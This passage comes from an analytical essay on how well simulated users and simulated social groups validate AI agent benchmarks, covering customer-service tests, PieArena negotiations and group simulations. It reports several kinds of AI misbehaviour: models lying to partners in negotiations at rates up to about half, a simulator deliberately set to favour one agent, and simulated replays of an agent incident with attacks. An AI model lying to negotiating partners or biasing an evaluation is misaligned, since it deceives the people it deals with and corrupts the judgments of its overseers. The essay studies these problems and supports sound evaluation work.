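| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Sounding unlike a person did not always distort the success rate, though. GPT-4o's style was among the least human, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by only 9.6 points on average across difficulty levels, close to the 8.1-point difference between one group of people and another. GPT-5.1 reacted to problems more like a person, but its gap was 17.2 points. A team that cares about success rates should compare them directly instead of checking whether the transcripts sound natural.

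Prompting models to behave more like people has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona that reflected their findings, some of its behaviours became more human, but the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points on 50 tasks.

The human figures are also imperfect, because the participants were only playing customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62.2% of them to the customer alone, compared with 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers. A participant who overlooks a request in the instructions makes the agent fail, but real customers can't make this mistake because they have no instructions. Success with real customers may therefore be higher than either study suggests, and the simulators' advantage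 smaller.

Human judgments of success also differed from the database check in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. Participants considered 67% of the conversations that passed the check successful, and 70.6% of those that failed it, so the check is almost useless for telling whether the customer was satisfied. Satisfaction is an imperfect standard too, since customers can't see the database and may believe they received a refund that was never issued. Using a model's ratings instead doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale.

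### Customers who break their instructions

A simulated customer can also fail to follow its own instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven models as customers in 375 tasks from later versions of τ-bench, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the customer. The customer had broken its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

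The most common violation was giving information too early. The instructions tell customers to wait until the agent asks, but one customer opened with its name and telephone number. Early disclosure lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, so it is hard to detect from the score. It still changed the test, because in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had volunteered information. Violations of the customer's goal were rarer but lowered the success rate by about 51 points.

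The true share of violations could be higher. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found no violation in 23 of 54 telephone-support conversations in which records showed that the customer had failed to take a required action on its simulated phone. It may also have reported violations that did not occur. It wrote the criteria itself, and only one person checked a sample of its verdicts.

A simulated customer can follow its instructions without resembling a person, and Jain and Sandhu did not make a comparison with people. Human participants forget requests and misread their instructions, so a customer that never does either may be less realistic. Such a customer is still useful for a controlled test because every agent has to find out the same information.

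Neither comparison with people shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. Seshadri and colleagues used one agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second agent, but did so to check whether the ranking of the simulators held. If simulated customers raised every agent's success rate by ten points, the agents' ranking would not change. But helpful simulated customers probably favour agents that rarely ask questions, which could reverse a ranking.

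Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. A team can combine the two results with

estimate = S_all + (H_sub − S_sub)

where S_all is the simulated success rate on all tasks, and H_sub and S_sub are the rates with people and with simulated customers on the smaller set. In this made-up example, people complete 100 of 1,000 tasks with each agent:

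| Agent | Simulated, all tasks | Simulated, 100 tasks | People, same 100 tasks | Estimate for people, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, acts on the first message | 78% | 77% | 60% | 61% |
| B, asks questions first | 75% | 76% | 68% | 67% |

The correction is 17 points for A and 8 for B, so applying the same correction to both agents would have kept the wrong order. With only 100 human conversations per agent, each estimate has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the team would need more human conversations to be confident that B is better.

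### A simulator that favours one agent

Several research groups have built test suites for user simulators. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked four of these suites by deliberately introducing faults into a simulator. They had GPT-5.6 Terra replay each person's part in real sessions where people had worked with agents on web apps, games and other projects. They then changed its setup in ten ways, such as telling it to approve broken work, pursue a different goal or favour a particular agent.

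SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. VISTA's best score almost always ranked a group of simulated users who approved broken work above a sound group. The behavioural index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, which compares groups of conversations on features such as politeness, detected none of the faults. Its designers intended the approach for other interactive tests too, but had tried it only on customer service tasks.

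All four suites missed the favouritism. This matters most for a benchmark that ranks agents, because a biased user can change the ranking while each conversation still looks reasonable. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed a suite that detected all ten faults, but this result is less impressive because they developed the suite in response to the gaps they had found.

The new suite and SimulatorArena also differed little in one test of detecting favouritism. Favouritism lowered the new suite's measure of agreement between rankings by 0.04 and SimulatorArena's by 0.03, but only the first drop was statistically significant. A second test, which measured how often a sound set of conversations scored higher than a biased one, showed a clearer difference. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When all the conversations with the favoured agent were biased, the new suite was right 99% of the time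 and the best of the other four 64%. When a tenth of them were biased, the new suite was right only 55% of the time, so it would probably miss mild favouritism too.

Benchmark designers can make favouritism less likely by hiding which company made each agent and by comparing results across simulated users from several model families. The comparison is more useful, because hiding the company may not be enough if a model favours a style similar to its own.

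### What PieArena's students add

PieArena provides a second comparison with people, this time with trained negotiators. Besides a tournament between models, it includes negotiations by business school students at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, 23 pairs of students agreed on the terms of a job offer, and Zhu and colleagues calculated how much of the largest possible joint gain each pair achieved. In the same exercise, they had each model negotiate against a copy of itself, with and without a scaffold that tracks the other side's preferences and plans ahead.

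| Pair | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.874 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The comparison with students lets readers judge whether 0.800 is a good result. But copies of a model may find good deals partly because they share habits, so GPT-5's 0.960 doesn't show how well it and a person would do together.

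Students also negotiated the price of a property against GPT-5, with the student always selling and GPT-5 always buying. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average in 68 balanced sessions. In the contractor negotiation discussed earlier, the favoured role alone was worth about 62%, so the property sessions don't show how much of GPT-5's lead came from skill and how much from being the buyer.

A second exercise, a job negotiation over several terms, assigned the roles at random. GPT-5 had the scaffold, and the students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation. GPT-5 took 46.2% and the students 53.8%, but with 40 sessions the difference was not significant. The result is compatible with equal skill and with a moderate advantage for either side.

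These sessions calibrate only GPT-5, against one group of people, so they can't show whether PieArena's ranking of 13 models would hold against people. Testing the ranking would be practical for price haggling. Detecting a 10-point difference between two models would take about 31 human sessions per model if shares vary by about 14 percentage points from one session to the next, as they did between models. For the job negotiation, where shares varied by about 28 points, it would take about 124 sessions per model. People may well vary more than models do, which would raise both numbers.

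### Do simulated groups behave like human groups?

Some claims are about a whole group, such as how quickly a rumour spreads or whether workers stay on strike. Anthis and colleagues (2025) presented using language models to simulate people as a promising method for social science. Critics accept that the simulated conversations are often convincing, but question whether being convincing is the right test.

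Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers that simulate groups of people with language models, including *Generative Agents* and SOTOPIA. In 22 of them, the main form of validation was subjective, such as asking judges whether the behaviour was believable or noting that it resembled a known social pattern, and 15 of those used no other form. Most of the 35 papers relied on a single run.

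The review's most useful objection applies even to the papers that compared their results with data. A simulation of a social network may be built to show how a new recommendation algorithm would change people's behaviour, yet its designers often check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. That check tells them little unless the algorithm uses the style of a post. They need to know when people react to each other and how the platform affects those reactions. The review's search ended in March 2025, so its counts describe an early stage of the field.

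*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) adds that a correct outcome may come from the wrong process. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Carl Craver, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. The sticks predict a person's correct answers well, but not the mistakes that person would make when tired. Likewise, a simulated strike could match past strikes and still give a wrong forecast if the employer tried something new.

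Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that simulations often leave out the environment. The same people can behave very differently under different voting rules, prices or moderation policies. If a simulation consists only of agents exchanging messages, its designers can represent a new rule only by describing it in the prompt. They then learn how the model responds to a description of the rule, which may differ from how people respond to its consequences.

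A more direct test is to simulate a published experiment and see whether its effect reappears. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, did this for 30 tasks drawn from classic studies of people. In each task they changed one social factor, such as a penalty, and compared how the simulated group behaved with and without it. They also asked each model directly which way the effect would go. The score for both was

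net score = share of results in the right direction − share in the opposite direction

GLM-5.3 did best of the eight models. Its direct predictions scored 0.847, but its simulations scored only 0.453. In the simulations, 66.0% of the results were in the right direction, 20.7% were reversed and the rest showed no effect. All eight models were better at predicting the effect than at reproducing it. Giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation raised its simulation score to 0.520, but the improvement was not significant.

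An example from the paper shows how individually realistic agents can produce the wrong group result. Two people each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again. The first always repeats their choice. If the second can't see that choice, they also repeat their own, and the two match half the time. If the second can see it, they copy it, so the two always match. Now suppose a model replaces the second person and behaves the same way, except that when it can see the first person's choice, it picks the opposite. The model and the person it replaces both choose each number half the time, so comparing their individual choices would show no difference. But showing the first person's choice raises the matching rate from 50% to 100% with people and lowers it from 50% to 0% with the model.

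Zheng, Yao and colleagues believe that such errors accumulate along a chain of reactions. The simulations did worse on tasks with more steps between cause and outcome, which is consistent with this explanation. This is only a correlation across 30 tasks, however, and longer tasks may be harder for other reasons.

Some features of the test probably exaggerate the gap between predicting and simulating. The models may have read about these classic studies, in which case their predictions are partly recall. The scoring also counted any measurable difference, however small, as an effect. If a simulated group doesn't react to the change, random variation will push about half of its results in each direction, leaving a net score near zero. A low score can therefore result from too much noise as well as from a wrong reaction.

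Prompt wording is a more serious problem. Across five wordings of one shared instruction, GLM-5.3's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593. That range is wider than the range across all eight models, which ran from 0.140 to 0.453.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *HumanStudy-Bench*. They reconstructed 12 published experiments, gave ten models the original instructions, and applied the original statistical tests to the responses. Agreement with people was limited and inconsistent, and larger models did not reliably do better. *HumanStudy-Bench* scores the size of an effect separately from whether it appears, because a simulation could reproduce a real effect but exaggerate it tenfold.

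Most critics still see a use for these simulations. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) consider them valuable for educational games and defensible for developing hypotheses, provided that the patterns survive new runs, paraphrased prompts and a change of model. They reject the simulations for precise forecasts, such as election results. Given the evidence from *Bias Cascade*, this is a sensible limit for now, because a simulation that gets the direction right two times in three can suggest an experiment but can't replace it.

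### The case for an unrealistic contest

Benchmark builders can reply that they never claimed to model society. A chess tournament ranks players fairly without resembling anything outside chess. Vezhnevets and colleagues treat evaluation and social modelling as separate purposes. Larooij and Törnberg themselves hold that a simulation needs to be only as accurate as its purpose requires, which supports this reply.

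The reply holds for claims about the contest itself. If agent A scores higher than agent B against the same partners under the same rules, the result stands even if no human merchant behaves like those partners. The same is true of a claim that a particular scaffold helps a model in that game. An unrealistic test can also show that a model can do something, such as keep a secret for twenty turns or deceive a partner.

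A model's win in a simulated negotiation doesn't show that it will sell more to a company's customers, and keeping its promises to other models doesn't show that it will keep them to people. Most readers of a benchmark called a test of negotiation or cooperation will draw such conclusions, and its designers often do too. Designers can avoid the problem by naming the partners in the claim, for instance "best at haggling with Gemma 2".

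The reply also doesn't apply to faults that make the comparison between agents unfair. Even if realism doesn't matter, the comparison is unfair when a simulated customer reveals more to one agent than to another, or favours one company's agent. An evaluator who makes no claims about people can skip the comparison with humans, but still needs the kind of checks that Jain and Sandhu ran on their simulated customers.

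### When the other side is also an AI agent

If a fruit merchant sells to other companies' AI purchasing agents, a simulated buyer running on GPT-5 doesn't need to behave like a person. Its odd politeness and its habit of giving details too early are part of what the merchant will face. The result still covers only the models, scaffolds and incentives in the test, which may not be representative of those the merchant will encounter.

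For PieArena, Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and selected 13 to test. Among other things, they required a model to walk away reliably when no acceptable deal existed. This screening improves the tournament, but a deployed negotiator may meet the agents it removed, and an aggressive style might earn much more from them.

Scaffolds also changed the models' ranking. In negotiations over several issues, ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th to 7th when every model received the planning scaffold, and Grok 3 Mini rose from 11th to 8th. A company that tests models without scaffolds could therefore misjudge which deployed products will bargain hardest.

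The situation affected conduct even more. According to PieArena's judges, o4-mini-high's lying rate was 6.4% in negotiations over several issues and 46.8% in negotiations over price alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. A buyer who had seen only the first kind of negotiation would have expected far more honesty than it got in the second.

Deployed agents may also meet the same partners again, but PieArena's negotiations are separate, so a bad reputation doesn't hurt a model in later ones. Models with a better reputation among the judges tended to take a smaller share of the surplus, by about 2.3 percentage points for each 0.1 on the reputation scale. In a market where buyers can choose their sellers, the better reputation might be worth more than those 2.3 points.

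A simple calculation shows how much of the deployed population a benchmark has to cover. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, agent A leads agent B by d in the benchmark, and a share h of the partners in deployment are of types that the benchmark did not include. The agents behave as tested with all the others, who appear in the same proportions as before. In the worst case, A scores 0 with every unfamiliar partner and B scores 1. A is still certain to stay ahead only if

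(1 − h)d > h

For a lead of 0.10, h has to be below 9%, and for a lead of 0.30 it can be up to 23%. The worst case is unlikely, so a lead will often survive a larger share of unfamiliar partners, but that conclusion relies on an assumption about those partners rather than on the test.

Comparing a simulated population of agents with a deployed one would provide some evidence of whether results carry over, which is otherwise assumed. The Concordia Contest, SocialGym and PieArena didn't attempt this. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, looks like a natural place to start. Li and Tao mention reports that tens of thousands of agents there developed systems of government and a religion. Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation used personas from Moltbook, but they rotated the models, so it was not a copy of the network.

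The closest existing comparison involves a single agent. Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations of the Claude Mythos 5 incident produced attacks similar to the real ones, which shows that a simulation can reproduce behaviour that has already occurred outside it. Predicting such behaviour beforehand is harder, but more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

A company that already runs negotiating agents could test such a prediction with its own records. Before launching a new agent, the team would simulate negotiations with the agent's expected partners and record the deal rate, the average price and the share of broken promises. A month after launch, it would compare these figures with the real ones, separately for familiar and unfamiliar partners. If only the results for unfamiliar partners differed, the team would need to add new partners to the simulation. If familiar partners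 had also behaved differently, it should first check whether their models, instructions or incentives had changed.
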